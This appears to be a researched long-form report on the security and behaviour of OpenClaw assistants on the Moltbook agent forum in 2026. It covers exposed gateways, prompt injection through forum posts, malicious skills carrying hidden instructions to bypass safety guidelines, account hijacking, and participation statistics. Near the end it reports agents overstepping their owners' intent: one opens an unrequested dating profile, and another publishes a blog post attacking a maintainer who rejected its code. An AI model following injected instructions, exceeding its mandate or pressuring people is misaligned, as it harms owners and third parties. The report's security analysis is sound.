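An assistant can read more than its owner's notes and chat history. Most owners installed OpenClaw to get work done, which requires access to files, accounts and sometimes money. *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026), which the security company Palo Alto Networks published the day after Moltbook opened, lists browsing, shopping, reading and writing files, sending email and scheduling appointments among the things the program could already do.

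| What the owner grants | What the assistant can do with it | What an error or an intruder can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Summarise and edit documents | Copy, alter or delete them |
| Command line | Install and run software | Run nearly anything the owner could run |
| Browser | Shop and fill in forms | Act on sites where the owner is logged in |
| Email and calendar | Answer mail and arrange meetings | Write in the owner's name and read password resets |
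| Chat accounts | Take orders from a phone | Read private messages and contact the owner's friends |
| Stored keys | Use paid services and forum accounts | Spend the owner's money and post as the assistant |

Combining permissions makes an assistant more useful and, for the same reason, more dangerous. An assistant that can read email but not send it can only report that a client wants a meeting. If it can also send email, it can arrange the meeting, but it can also forward the client's confidential contract to a stranger.

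An owner quoted in Composio's *OpenClaw is a Security Nightmare Dressed Up as a Daydream* had given the assistant a bank login and access to a calendar, notes and contacts, and accepted that it could in theory drain the bank account. The owner compared this with trusting a human assistant, who could run off with a credit card, but recognised that the risks were different and included prompt injection, the model's own errors and the owner's configuration mistakes.

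Agentic AI's *OpenClaw*, an entry in an online handbook, treats the program as the main example of the "lethal trifecta", Willison's term for an agent that can see private data, reads text from untrusted people, and can send information out. An ordinary heartbeat visit to Moltbook combines all three. The assistant has the owner's chats in its context window, reads posts by strangers' agents, and can send text through at least the forum's API. It may be able to send text much more widely, because according to OpenClaw's *Security*, an assistant with the messaging tool can by default write across conversations and chat apps. If the model followed instructions in a malicious Moltbook post, the assistant could therefore message the owner's contacts on WhatsApp.

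MITRE (2026), an American research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, investigated OpenClaw in February and concluded that a single planted instruction could give an outsider lasting control of an assistant.

Many owners ran their assistant on a separate machine as a precaution. *Agents Unleashed* reports that Mac minis sold out as hobbyists looked for computers to run assistants around the clock. A separate Mac protects the files on the owner's laptop, but it does little to protect an email account the owner has connected to the assistant.

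### The gateway as a network service

Someone who gets control of the gateway doesn't need to trick the model. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the gateway accepts connections on port 18789, a numbered entry point on the machine. The same port serves the control page, where the owner can chat with the assistant and change its settings in a browser.

On an ordinary installation the gateway listens only on the loopback address, which programs on other machines cannot reach. A forum poster needs nothing more, because the assistant makes outgoing connections to Moltbook and to chat services such as Telegram. Home routers also normally block connections from outside. For a home installation to become reachable from the internet, somebody usually has to change something, and there are several ways to do it:

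- An owner who wants to open the control page from work sets the gateway to listen on the home network, then has the router forward port 18789 to it.
- An owner moves the assistant to a rented server. The server has a public address and may have no firewall in front of it, so a single changed setting can be enough.
- An owner runs the gateway in a container, walled off from the rest of the machine. There it listens on every available address by default so that connections can get into the container at all. Whether the internet can reach it depends on how the owner has connected the container to the outside.
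- An owner puts a reverse proxy in front of the gateway. This is a program that receives visitors from the internet and passes them on. If it runs on the same machine, all visitors can appear to be local, and the gateway trusts local connections more than others.

Early in the year, the security company Tenable warned owners that a badly configured proxy could let visitors bypass authentication. The current gateway rejects connections from a local proxy that the owner has not listed. For personal use, OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* recommends private encrypted connections, such as an SSH tunnel or the networking service Tailscale, which let the owner connect while the gateway stays on loopback.

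Anyone who reaches the gateway should have to supply a token or a password. In current versions, the setup program generates a token, and the gateway refuses to start on an address that other machines can reach without some form of authentication. The token gives full access, and there is no limited version for guests. Without authentication, according to Mintlify's *Security Guide*, anyone on the same network "can fully control your gateway".

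While OpenClaw was still called Moltbot, the hacker Jamieson O'Reilly showed that an intruder could get in through an exposed assistant and reach everything its owner had connected to it, including Signal messages, as 404 Media reported in *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*. Signal encrypts messages between phones, but this doesn't protect them from an intruder who breaks into an assistant with access to the account.

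### How many gateways could strangers find?

Security companies scan the whole internet and keep searchable records of the systems that respond. In Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, the researcher Silas Cutler searched such records for web pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control" and found 21,639 on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Most still required a token, so a stranger could load these control pages but use far fewer of them. The count may have missed some pages because the search did not include the name OpenClaw, which the project had adopted the day before.

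In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, João Cruz of Bitsight counted more than 30,000 copies of OpenClaw between 27 January and 8 February. Because the total covers 13 days, it can include copies that were online for only an afternoon.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 9 February that SecurityScorecard's researchers had found control pages at 28,663 internet addresses in 76 countries. They flagged 12,812 copies as vulnerable to remote code execution, which means an attacker could run programs on the machine. That is 45%, but the same report puts the exploitable share at 63%, so the two figures probably have different bases. Agentic AI later gave 63% as the share running without authentication. Lacking authentication is a different fault from having an unpatched security hole, and a gateway can have either without the other.

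The researchers also linked 549 exposed copies to earlier breaches. This is a reason to worry about those owners, but it doesn't show that anyone got in through OpenClaw.

SiliconANGLE blames the exposure partly on OpenClaw listening on all network addresses "out of the box", but Censys and OpenClaw both describe loopback as the default. The exception for containers or owners following a bad setup guide might explain the disagreement.

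Later counts are even harder to reconcile. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives a higher figure from SecurityScorecard, whose total eventually reached 135,000, the number the publisher O'Reilly cites. In March, Etay Maor of Cato Networks ran a Censys search during an interview and got almost 500,000, about double the previous week's number, according to a repost on Claw Times. But longform.social reports that Censys confirmed only 63,070 live instances on 31 March.

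| Researcher or company | Date in 2026 | Count | What was counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silas Cutler, Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Control pages with the older names, most asking for a token |
| João Cruz, Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Copies seen at any time in the period |
| SecurityScorecard | 9 February | 28,663 | Addresses with a control page |
| SecurityScorecard | February | 135,000 | Exposed copies |
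| Etay Maor, Cato Networks | March | Almost 500,000 | Results of a live search |
| Censys | 31 March | 63,070 | Live copies identified by how the program responded |

The last two figures both come from Censys' data and differ by a factor of eight. A broad search can count one machine several times or include other software that looks similar, so the smaller figure is probably more accurate. longform.social compares that smaller figure with SecurityScorecard's 135,000 and reports a fall of 53% in six weeks. Exposure may well have fallen, but the two companies counted differently, so the comparison can't show by how much.

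longform.social makes a better point about what a scan leaves out. Closing a port removes the assistant from the count without changing what it is allowed to do.

### Flaws in the program and in its skills

The best-known early vulnerability, CVE-2026-25253, affected even gateways that were not exposed. Adversa AI, which gives its severity as 8.8 out of 10, explains that a malicious web page could steal the gateway token of an owner who visited it. The attacker could then switch off the assistant's protections and run commands on the machine. The attack went through the owner's browser, so it worked even against a gateway that listened only on loopback and that no scan would have found.

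On 3 February, *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) described a search for gateways with this flaw and noted that their control interfaces store keys for several AI services. The developers had released patches before SecurityScorecard's scan, but many of the copies it found were out of date. OpenClaw has no central way to update them, so each owner has to install the patches.

Researchers reported many more flaws during the year. Two early ones let an attacker slip commands into text that the program passed to the command line. GitLab's list of security advisories includes a case in which OpenClaw could start a service for controlling the sandboxed browser without authentication. In May the security company Cyera found four critical flaws that an attacker could chain together. ClawSpiral's *OpenClaw News*, a page written by an OpenClaw assistant, reported that the developers had patched them.

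Attackers can also get in through skills, because an owner can install a harmful one even on a fully patched gateway. In January, Cisco's AI security team tested a third-party skill called "What Would Elon Do?" The newsletter littlehakr reports nine security findings, two of them critical. The skill silently sent data to an outside server and contained instructions for the assistant to bypass its safety guidelines. Cisco also criticised the skill registry for failing to vet submissions properly.

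Cisco's test used a deliberately malicious skill, so it shows what such a skill can do but not how common they are. Li and colleagues cite a scan of 42,447 skills that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1%, but a vulnerability can be an honest mistake, so that figure doesn't measure malice. They also describe a campaign in February that compromised at least 1,184 skills in one large marketplace to steal passwords and keys. According to Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem*, the attackers mainly wanted a single file where OpenClaw kept its keys in plain text, which any skill could read.

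### Which defaults changed during 2026

The developers tightened access to the assistant first. OpenClaw's *clawdbot 2026.1.8* (2026), the early January release notes, announces that direct messages are locked down by default on every chat service. On most channels, a stranger who writes to the assistant now gets a pairing code, and the assistant ignores the message until the owner approves the sender. According to HackingPassion, version 2026.1.29 made authentication on the gateway mandatory.

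In February, OpenClaw began to treat web content as untrusted by default and to mark it as external before the model receives it (OpenClaw, 2026). These labels help but don't guarantee safety. A test version from the end of March tightened the checks for dangerous code when an owner installs a skill or plugin (OpenClaw, 2026). These checks would find little in Moltbook's skill, which is mostly English text.

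**Secret storage** improved more slowly. By 26 February, OpenClaw's *Secrets management* (2026) described secret references, which let a settings file point to a key kept elsewhere, such as in a password manager. They were optional, and "Plaintext still works" appeared near the top of the page. If an owner moved nine of ten keys, the assistant could still read the tenth, along with any old copies in backups. The current *Secrets management* page adds a shared secret store and a proxy with a list of permitted destinations.

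**Tool allowlists** let an owner choose which tools an assistant gets. If a tool is on both the allowed and the forbidden list, the assistant can't use it. An owner can also set up a second assistant with its own list. For an owner who mainly wants to take part in Moltbook, a separate assistant with web access, its own notes and no email is probably the best protection available, though it will know less about the owner's daily life to use in its posts.

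**Sandboxing** changed least. A sandbox runs the assistant's tools in a restricted environment, by default a container, so a bad command can do less damage. According to the OpenClaw README, tools in the main session run directly on the owner's machine unless the owner configures a sandbox. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* calls the sandbox an imperfect boundary that still limits the damage "when the model does something dumb".

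The "non-main" sandbox setting may protect an assistant that visits forums less than its owner expects. It sandboxes group chats and other side sessions but not the main session, where heartbeats normally ran in early 2026. An assistant that read Moltbook during a heartbeat would therefore normally have had full access to the machine, even if its owner had chosen this setting to contain strangers' text.

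A stricter setting sandboxes every session, but the standard container has no network connection, so the download commands in Moltbook's skill would fail until the owner allowed network access. Some owners may have turned the sandbox off instead.

When version 2.0 came out in August, The Register objected that the sandbox was still off by default. It also found that the secret store did not encrypt its contents on disk and that the new shared sessions had no network or file-system boundaries. Version 2.0 did add some controls. OpenClaw's release notes list roles for people with limited access, a record of decisions about the assistant's actions, and permissions that let the owner approve a recurring job once and revoke the approval later.

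### The maintainers' position, and NanoClaw

OpenClaw's maintainers say that the defaults are conservative: "Run on those defaults and you are in good shape." Their `openclaw security audit` command checks whether an owner's settings have become riskier. OpenClaw's *docs* warn against putting the control page on the public internet, because it is not hardened for that. *Secrets, storage, and logs* recommends encrypting the disk and, if other people use the machine, running the gateway under its own user account.

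Their security model assumes one trusted operator for each gateway. According to OpenClaw's maintainers, the program is not a security boundary between hostile users who share an assistant, so people who don't trust each other should run separate gateways. The maintainers therefore close some security reports because the behaviour described follows from the design.

This is a fair answer to many of the scans, since an owner who kept the gateway on loopback and installed updates would not have appeared in them. It is a weaker answer for an assistant on a forum, because posts from people and agents on Moltbook who are not operators of the owner's gateway still reach a model that can use the operator's tools. On the default settings, the model's judgement is then the main protection for the owner's files.

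The audience has also changed. In January a maintainer could tell people who didn't understand the command line to stay away. The simpler installer in OpenClaw 2.0 lets them start quickly, and they are the least likely to find an optional sandbox. Thoughtworks, a consultancy, had put OpenClaw in its "Caution" category in April, calling it "permission-hungry by nature", and restricted it on its own systems.

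NanoClaw, the container-based alternative, isolates its agents by design. VentureBeat judged in August that NanoClaw had a smaller attack surface than OpenClaw 2.0 and might suit organisations that want a narrower boundary. If a NanoClaw agent runs a destructive command, the damage should be limited to the container and any folders the owner has shared with it. But a container cannot protect accounts the agent is supposed to use. An agent with permission to send email can still send the wrong email, and one with a Moltbook key can still follow a stranger's instructions about what to post.

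### Who else can post as the assistant?

Anyone who controls an exposed gateway can post under the assistant's name. They can message the assistant and ask for a post, which the owner's usual model writes in its usual style. They can use the command line to send their own text with the stored forum key, without involving the model. They can copy the key and post from another computer while the key remains valid. They can also edit the persona file or the local checklist and leave, so that the assistant produces the posts they want on its normal schedule.

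An account's posts may therefore come from something other than its owner or its model. Moltbook's server receives a valid key in every case, and the owner's claim on X only shows who set the account up. An intruder who can get the files doesn't need the gateway. littlehakr reports that common password-stealing programs had started to look for OpenClaw's credentials and memory files, and memory was one of the places suggested in Moltbook's skill for keeping the key.

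The owner's records may not show who told the assistant to post, either. OpenClaw treats requests made with the gateway's shared token as coming from the owner. If an intruder used that token to send an instruction to post, the instruction could appear in the transcript as if the owner had typed it.

There is no good count of how often any of this happened on Moltbook. Most of the gateways in the Censys scan required a token, and an intruder with access to somebody's email and bank account would gain more from using those than from posting on a forum. In the first days, the site's own unsecured database was an easier route into any account. Hijacking is unlikely to explain ordinary posting by thousands of accounts. It matters more when people cite a single startling post as evidence of what agents want, because one intruder could have written it.

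## How many forum accounts were active assistants, and how long did they stay?

Within days of opening, Moltbook reported 1.5 million AI agents on its homepage. That number counted registered accounts, most of which had no owner and never wrote anything, so it is a poor guide to how many assistants took part.

### Registered, claimed, writing, active

At first, Moltbook did not limit how many accounts one program could create. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* points out that a simple loop could have registered millions. Neowin reported that one researcher's agent had registered 500,000 accounts, about a third of the total shown on the homepage at the time.

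An account becomes "human-verified", the homepage's term, when its owner claims it with a post on X. On 6 June the homepage listed 2,895,874 registered agents, of which 206,839 (7%) were verified.

In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) merged three collections of public posts and comments and found 181,585 accounts that had posted or commented by 15 June. The newest total is 184,909, from the October version of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* by De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026). They also found that the number of accounts active each week peaked near 124,000, about two thirds of that total, and later fell to less than a tenth of the peak.

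Two other papers help date the growth. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) found 46,872 accounts in a collection covering about half of the posts from the first 12 days. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reported that the homepage showed a total of more than 2.8 million accounts in mid-February.

| Date in 2026 | Registered | Claimed by an owner | Had posted or commented | Source |
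|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 1 February | 1.5 million | About 17,000 owners | | Wiz |
| 5 February | Over 1.6 million | | | Fortune |
| 8 February | | | At least 46,872 | *Behind the Prompt* |
| Mid-February | Over 2.8 million | | | Chen and colleagues |
| 9 March | | | 120,811 (posts only) | *Form Without Function* |
| 29 April | 2,888,068 | 204,940 | | Moltbook's homepage |
| 6 June | 2,895,874 | 206,839 | | Moltbook's homepage |
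| 15 June | | | 181,585 | Lai and colleagues |
| October | | | 184,909 | Garcia |

Registrations nearly stopped after mid-February. Between 29 April and 6 June the number of verified agents rose by 1,899, or 50 a day. This is consistent with De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, who report a few tens of newly active accounts a day for the later period.

At that rate, newcomers can't explain most of the rise from 120,811 accounts in March to 181,585 in June, which is probably due to better coverage. Of the 120,852 accounts in the crawl behind *Form Without Function*, only 41 had commented without posting, so the crawler presumably missed many accounts that only commented. Lai and colleagues found that 65% of the items in their merged data appeared in just one of the three collections. Even the merged data contain only about 58% of the comments that Moltbook's counter showed in early June. These gaps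 also make it hard to interpret the roughly 25,000 verified accounts missing from their data, since some may have commented without any crawler saving the comment.

### Did each owner run 88 agents?

Wiz divided 1.5 million registered agents by about 17,000 owners, got 88 per owner, and concluded that Moltbook was largely "humans operating fleets of bots". By contrast, *Form Without Function*, using data collected up to 9 March, found that only eight of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents had more than one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms.

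The two calculations cover different accounts. Wiz's 1.5 million included every registration, claimed or not. If each of the 17,000 owners had claimed one agent, the ratio would still have been 88 to one, and more than 98% of the accounts would have had no owner in the database. The later study examined only profiles with a linked owner, so it left out the unclaimed accounts that made Wiz's ratio so high.

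Unclaimed accounts matter much more for Moltbook's publicity than for what appeared on the forum. Every profile in *Behind the Prompt* had owner data, as did 97% of the accounts that Lai and colleagues collected. Wiz's conclusion about fleets of bots therefore doesn't follow from its ratio, at least for the accounts that were posting.

The conclusion that there were no bot farms doesn't follow either, because *Form Without Function* treats each linked X account as a separate human, and one person can open several. Most of the linked accounts were blank profiles, and the typical one had no followers. They could belong to people who rarely use X, or somebody could have opened them in bulk to claim agents. If Moltbook let each X account claim only one agent, the one-to-one pattern would just result from that rule.

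There is better evidence of real people behind the agents that lasted. In August, Lai and colleagues looked up the X accounts of 1,494 owners whose agents had been active for at least four weeks. Of these accounts, 213 had been suspended, renamed or deleted. The remaining 1,281 included 357 that linked to a personal website or a page of links, which is more effort than most people would put into a throwaway account.

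### How many ran OpenClaw?

Papers on Moltbook often assume that its agents run on OpenClaw. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia state that all of them do, and *Form Without Function* describes every agent as fetching the forum checklist every 30 minutes. Moltbook's public data can't confirm either statement. The fields that Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) collected for each post and comment in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* include the author's karma and a spam flag but nothing about the agent's software. Profiles are little help because only 1.5% name a language model (usually Claude), and owners can use the same model with different programs.

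The best guess is still that most of the real assistants that joined in the first days ran on OpenClaw. Moltbook's instructions referred to OpenClaw's files and schedule, and OpenClaw's popularity was growing rapidly that same week. But this evidence is circumstantial, and it isn't enough to estimate what percentage ran on OpenClaw.

Other assistants could also use the site. For a study, Ting and colleagues had a Hermes agent, running the model Minimax 2.7, collect 3,050 posts and 5,839 comments through the official API. This shows that other software could read the forum, but it is not an example of posting. One owner interviewed by Lai and colleagues had connected an agent to an existing investment-analysis system, which suggests that some posting agents were also custom-built.

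Some accounts probably had no language model, because a short script can send posts to the API all day. About 533,000 posts in m/general, or 41% of all the posts that *Form Without Function* collected, were automated attempts to mint cryptocurrency tokens. Each was a short template with a token name and an amount, which a script could fill in, although an owner could also have had an assistant do it.

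Other posts look more clearly scripted. In at least 15 of them, the same hacking command failed because it lacked the same required option. An assistant that reads error messages would normally have corrected the command. The most active account still writing in March had produced 58,995 posts and comments, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them. That is far too fast for an assistant that opens a thread and waits for a model to write a reply.

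### The February crowd

Minting probably inflated the number of active accounts as well as the number of posts. According to *Form Without Function*, 24,478 new accounts appeared in the week before 8 February and 68,629 in the week after. Accounts in the later group averaged about four actions on their first day, nearly all posts. The number of accounts active each day peaked at 33,790 on 11 February, during a surge of bulk posting in which comments almost disappeared.

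Chen and colleagues collected the posts still accessible on 16 February and found only 6,926 authors for the whole week from 10 February. The most likely reason for the difference is that Moltbook had been deleting spam. The researchers compared their collection with an earlier one and found that the site had removed 89% of the posts from 9 February. If deletions also explain the gap for 11 February, about four in five of the accounts active that day had no posts from that week left on the site by 16 February.

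Lai and colleagues tried to isolate agents that ran continuously on a schedule, excluding those that people ran by hand or had abandoned. They applied the first four requirements below in turn. The last two rows show how many of the remaining accounts lasted.

| Requirement | Accounts left |
|---|---|
| None | 181,946 |
| At least 15 days between registration and last recorded activity | 135,860 |
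| At most one silence of more than seven days | 96,659 |
| At least ten posts and comments | 38,199 |
| Fairly regular intervals between them | 30,076 |
| Active in two or more calendar weeks | 7,646 |
| Active in four or more weeks, and at some point in the 12 weeks before mid-June | 1,595 |

The paper calls the group of 30,076 "active agents", but a script on a timer would pass these tests as easily as an assistant. On average, comments made up only 7% of the group's output, compared with 16% across all accounts. The researchers also measured how varied each account's writing was, on a scale where identical texts score 0 and two unrelated Reddit posts score about 0.89. In its first week, the typical account in this group scored 0.17, compared with 0.31 for the typical account overall. An account that publishes near-copies of one post and rarely replies is more likely to be minting tokens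 than joining discussions.

Accounts that lasted at least four weeks and had a linked owner behaved much more like forum members. About half of their output was comments, and their typical first-week variety score was 0.52. The 1,595 accounts in the last row are therefore the best available estimate of how many long-running assistants Moltbook had. They make up less than 1% of all the accounts that ever wrote there. The estimate is probably somewhat low, because the crawls missed many comments and the regular-interval requirement would exclude an assistant whose owner often prompted it at odd hours.

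### What it meant for an account to stop

*Form Without Function* found that 49,891 of the 53,809 Moltbook accounts with at least five posts and comments (92.7%) had stopped before its 40-day crawl ended, meaning they had written nothing in the crawl's last two days. This happened even though an entry in an assistant's local checklist should have kept bringing it back until somebody removed the entry or something broke.

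Elsewhere the paper gives 96.5%, probably because it uses a different base. If 96.5% of all 120,852 accounts had stopped, about 4,230 were still active at the end. The first calculation leaves 3,918 active accounts with five or more actions, so the remaining 300 or so would have fewer than five. We'd expect few of these, since an account with only one or two posts is unlikely to have made one of them in the final two days.

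The paper compares its 92.7% figure for Moltbook with Reddit communities, which keep roughly 50–60% of new users beyond their first week. The comparison is unfair to Moltbook because an assistant that wrote every day for a month and fell silent three days before the crawl ended counts as a dropout in the Moltbook figure but would count as retained in the Reddit one.

Many accounts were active for only a few minutes. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) measured the time between the first and last post or comment of 15,082 early accounts. The median was about two and a half minutes.

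| Time since first post or comment | Accounts still to write again |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 40.8% |
| 24 hours | 23.6% |
| 72 hours | 13.1% |

These figures understate how long accounts lasted, because an account that joined an hour before the end of the data could not last longer than an hour. The paper reports that average lifespans fell from 85 hours for the earliest arrivals to 0.7 hours for the latest, but the cut-off would produce a similar decline even if later arrivals tended to stay just as long. Under the original four-hour rule, an assistant's second scheduled visit came at least four hours after its first, so the 59.2% of accounts that wrote for less than an hour left no public record of a second scheduled visit.

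An assistant can read the forum on schedule for weeks without posting, answering HEARTBEAT_OK every time. This may have been common. Three quarters of the accounts met the first requirement in the table from Lai and colleagues, a last-active time recorded by Moltbook at least 15 days after registration, yet the typical account posted or commented in only one week. It is unclear what Moltbook counted as activity. If fetching the feed was enough, many assistants kept visiting long after their last post, but if the site updated the times for some other reason, the figure is not evidence of visits.

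Some assistants may have been silent because they were following the March checklist's advice against posting too readily. The checklist appeared about eight days before the crawl ended.

### Why they stopped

Lost keys are a good explanation for the accounts that stopped posting around 1 and 2 February, the most common time for accounts in *Form Without Function* to stop. The paper attributes this peak to a burst of newcomers who did not stay, but 404 Media reported that the site also went offline then and reset every agent's key after the database leak. An assistant with an old key could return on schedule and still be unable to post. A crawler would also record a dropout if an assistant forgot its account and registered another, as one agent described by Astral Codex Ten did.

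But the key reset can't explain why accounts that joined later also stopped. For many of the accounts from the week of 8 February, the simplest explanation is that a script had finished its work. A minting script has no checklist entry telling it to return, and its operator has little reason to restart it once the minting ends.

Ordinary accounts disappeared too. Among the posts that remained after Moltbook's deletions, Chen and colleagues counted 32,644 authors in the first 11 days and 6,926 in the week from 10 February. The second period is shorter, but not by enough to explain a fall of nearly four fifths.

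Cost is a weak explanation for departures this early. An account that stops within an hour has had little time to run up a bill, and many owners were still on flat-rate subscriptions in February. Cost is a more plausible explanation for assistants that stopped after several weeks, especially after Anthropic ended that arrangement in the spring.

Boredom seems more likely. All 11 owners interviewed by Lai and colleagues had joined Moltbook at least partly to explore, and such interest often fades after a few days. But if an owner tires of Moltbook and still uses OpenClaw for email, the checklist entry keeps working and the assistant keeps visiting. If the owner tires of OpenClaw altogether, they may close the laptop it runs on, which stops the gateway and all future visits.

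Among ordinary assistants, abandoned installations therefore probably caused more dropouts than owners deliberately withdrawing from the forum. The evidence is indirect, because Lai and colleagues recruited owners whose agents had kept going, rather than those who had left and could explain why.

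## What separates a standing instruction, a nudge and the agent's own choice?

Even when an assistant clearly runs an account, its posts don't show who or what decided on them. This is hard to work out partly because the phrase "the owner told it to" can refer to a sentence the owner typed a minute before the post or to a line in a file the owner has never opened.

A standing instruction is text somebody wrote in advance that applies every time the agent wakes up. A nudge is a message from the owner that prompts a particular post, topic or visit. A self-initiated choice is any part of the action that neither the instruction nor the nudge determined.

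Standing instructions come from different authors, and the owner's part in them varies accordingly:

| Author | Typical text | What the owner did |
|---|---|---|
| The software's makers | The heartbeat prompt, the default SOUL.md | Installed the program and left the text alone |
| The owner | A rewritten persona file, extra lines in the local checklist | Wrote the text or asked for it |
| The forum | skill.md, the forum checklist | Pasted a link once |

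The assistant can also write standing instructions for itself. If it adds a line to SOUL.md on Monday, that line is a standing instruction on Tuesday, and we'd have to look at what happened on Monday to find out whether the owner wanted it.

A single message can also be both a nudge and the source of a standing instruction. When an owner pastes the Moltbook link into a chat, it prompts the agent's first visit and results in a checklist entry that prompts every later one.

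*Autoreflection* quotes a post that shows how little a nudge may determine. On 29 January, an agent called S1nth wrote that its owner had told it to "go post and shit" while he scrolled on his phone. If that is true, the owner told S1nth to post but left the subject open. S1nth titled the post "I've Been Alive for 4 Hours and I Already Have Opinions". The title resembles the instruction "Have opinions" in OpenClaw's default persona file, so the theme may have come from Steinberger.

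An action is counted as the agent's own choice when no instruction or nudge is found to explain it, so it is easy to overestimate how often agents act on their own. If a private message prompted the action, outsiders can't see it and tend to credit the agent. It is often better to list the cause as unknown.

### Five questions about one post

In an invented example from early February 2026, an assistant works for a baker who left the heartbeat at 30 minutes, signed it up for Moltbook by pasting the link, and added "short sentences, dry humour" to SOUL.md. The assistant recently charged a customer twice because a summary of an old conversation left out a refund. One evening the baker types, "The refund mess would make a good story for your lobster friends." At 3:30 the next morning the assistant posts, "Today I learned that a summary can lose a refund. The customer noticed before I did."

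| Question | What instructions and nudges settled | What they left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the assistant wake? | OpenClaw's default interval | Nothing |
| Why did it visit Moltbook? | The forum's entry in the local checklist | Almost nothing |
| Why did it post and not stay silent? | The forum checklist prompted it to consider a post after 24 hours | Whether to post that night |
| Why this topic? | The baker's remark | Which part of the story to tell |
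| Why these words? | The baker's line about style | Nearly every word |

Small differences in wording can determine whether an instruction leaves the assistant a choice about posting. Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* describes signing up for the forum as adding a task to the heartbeat: "Fetch the latest posts from Moltbook and engage." An order to engage would come close to settling whether the assistant posts. Moltbook's actual checklist only had the assistant consider posting, so it could still stay silent.

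Moltbook's files did press agents to take part. A passage in Knostic's *The Mechanics Behind Moltbook* warns them that their profile is empty and that other agents wonder where they went. It pressures agents without commanding them to do anything, so the third question in the table often has a mixed answer.

In the baker's case, the model's freedom increases from the top of the table to the bottom, but this isn't a general rule. If the baker had dictated the text and asked the assistant to publish it at once, the nudge would have left the model nothing to decide.

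### Changing one source at a time

A counterfactual test can show how much a source mattered. We would restore the baker's assistant to its state before the post, change only one source, and run the heartbeat again. If the assistant still tells the refund story after we delete the baker's remark, the story did not depend on the remark. The Columbia researchers did something similar when they gave agents on Moltbook different persona files and the same checklist.

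We also have to decide what counts as the same post, since the assistant will rarely write exactly the same words again. The baker's remark might strongly affect the topic but not whether the assistant posts at all, so each of the five questions needs its own test.

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so one run in each condition isn't enough. Suppose the assistant posts about the refund in 14 of 20 runs with the remark and in 3 of 20 without it. The remark has raised the chance from 15% to 70%. If the remark never prevents a refund post that would otherwise have appeared, then about 79% of the refund posts made with it (55 of the 70 percentage points) depend on it. We still can't tell whether the post that appeared on the real night was one of them.

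Sources can also interact. Suppose the chance of a refund post is 70% with both the remark and the forum's 24-hour prompt, 15% with only the prompt, 10% with only the remark, and zero with neither. Removing the remark lowers the chance by 55 points, and removing the prompt lowers it by 60. These add up to 115 points, more than the 70 we wanted to explain, so we can't treat them as shares of the credit. The separate effects can also add up to too little. If the baker and the forum had each ordered a daily post, removing either order alone would change nothing, and both would look irrelevant until we removed them together.

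We also have to decide what to put in place of the source we remove. If we replace the baker's SOUL.md with OpenClaw's default, we measure the effect of the baker's edits. If we replace it with an empty file, we also remove Steinberger's text, and the result may be very different.

We can look for the agent's own choice by keeping every text it reads fixed and seeing what varies between runs, since we can't remove the choice and leave everything else in place. If 20 identical runs produce posts on 20 unrelated topics, the texts left the topic open and the result was random. If nearly all the posts are about memory although no text mentions it, the model has a stable tendency, which is a better candidate for the agent's own choice than a random result. Repeating the runs with another model would show whether the tendency is specific to the first model.

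Hardly anyone outside the baker's home could do any of this, because it requires the workspace files, the chat history, the forum's checklist and feed as they were that night, and the same version of the model. The baker could run the test on a copy of the assistant with posting switched off, if the session transcript preserved what the assistant read.

Asking the agent is much easier but less informative. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he asked his own agent whether its Moltbook posts were genuine or an imitation of humans, and it answered that they were some mixture. He remarked that this answer raises the same problem, because we still don't know how to interpret it. The agent also said it had tied its comment to the files it was debugging for him, which was more useful because Alexander could check it against the comment and the work.

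### A dating profile nobody asked for

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student, installed OpenClaw and told his agent to join Moltbook and other platforms because he "wanted to explore its capabilities". He then found that it was screening potential dates for him on MoltMatch, a site where agents look for partners on their owners' behalf. The agent's profile of Luo promised "a midnight ride to watch the city lights". Luo told the news agency AFP that he was looking for love, but that the profile didn't show who he really was (AFP, in the Taipei Times, 2026).

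Luo's instruction was a broad nudge. It meant the agent would open accounts, but apparently not that any of them would be for dating. How much the agent chose depends on how it found MoltMatch. If it found the site by working through a list of agent platforms, it was following the instruction almost literally. If it looked for ways to be useful and decided to help with Luo's dating life, it chose much more. Luo's description of events fits both possibilities. Repeating the instruction with "other discussion forums" in place of "other platforms" would show whether the loose wording was enough to produce the profile.

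The profile's text is easier to classify, because Luo did not dictate it. The model probably wrote it using whatever information it had about him in its files, along with a lot of romantic clichés.

AFP found another profile on MoltMatch that used photos of a freelance model in Malaysia, who had no agent and didn't use dating apps. Andy Chun, a professor of digital innovation in Hong Kong, thought a person had probably linked an agent to a fake X account with those photos. So MoltMatch had one profile that surprised the agent's owner and another that somebody had probably set up on purpose, and visitors had no reliable way to tell them apart.

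### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make the code faster. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project requires a human in the loop for new code and had reserved this task for beginners. The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words. The post was titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", according to Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied*.

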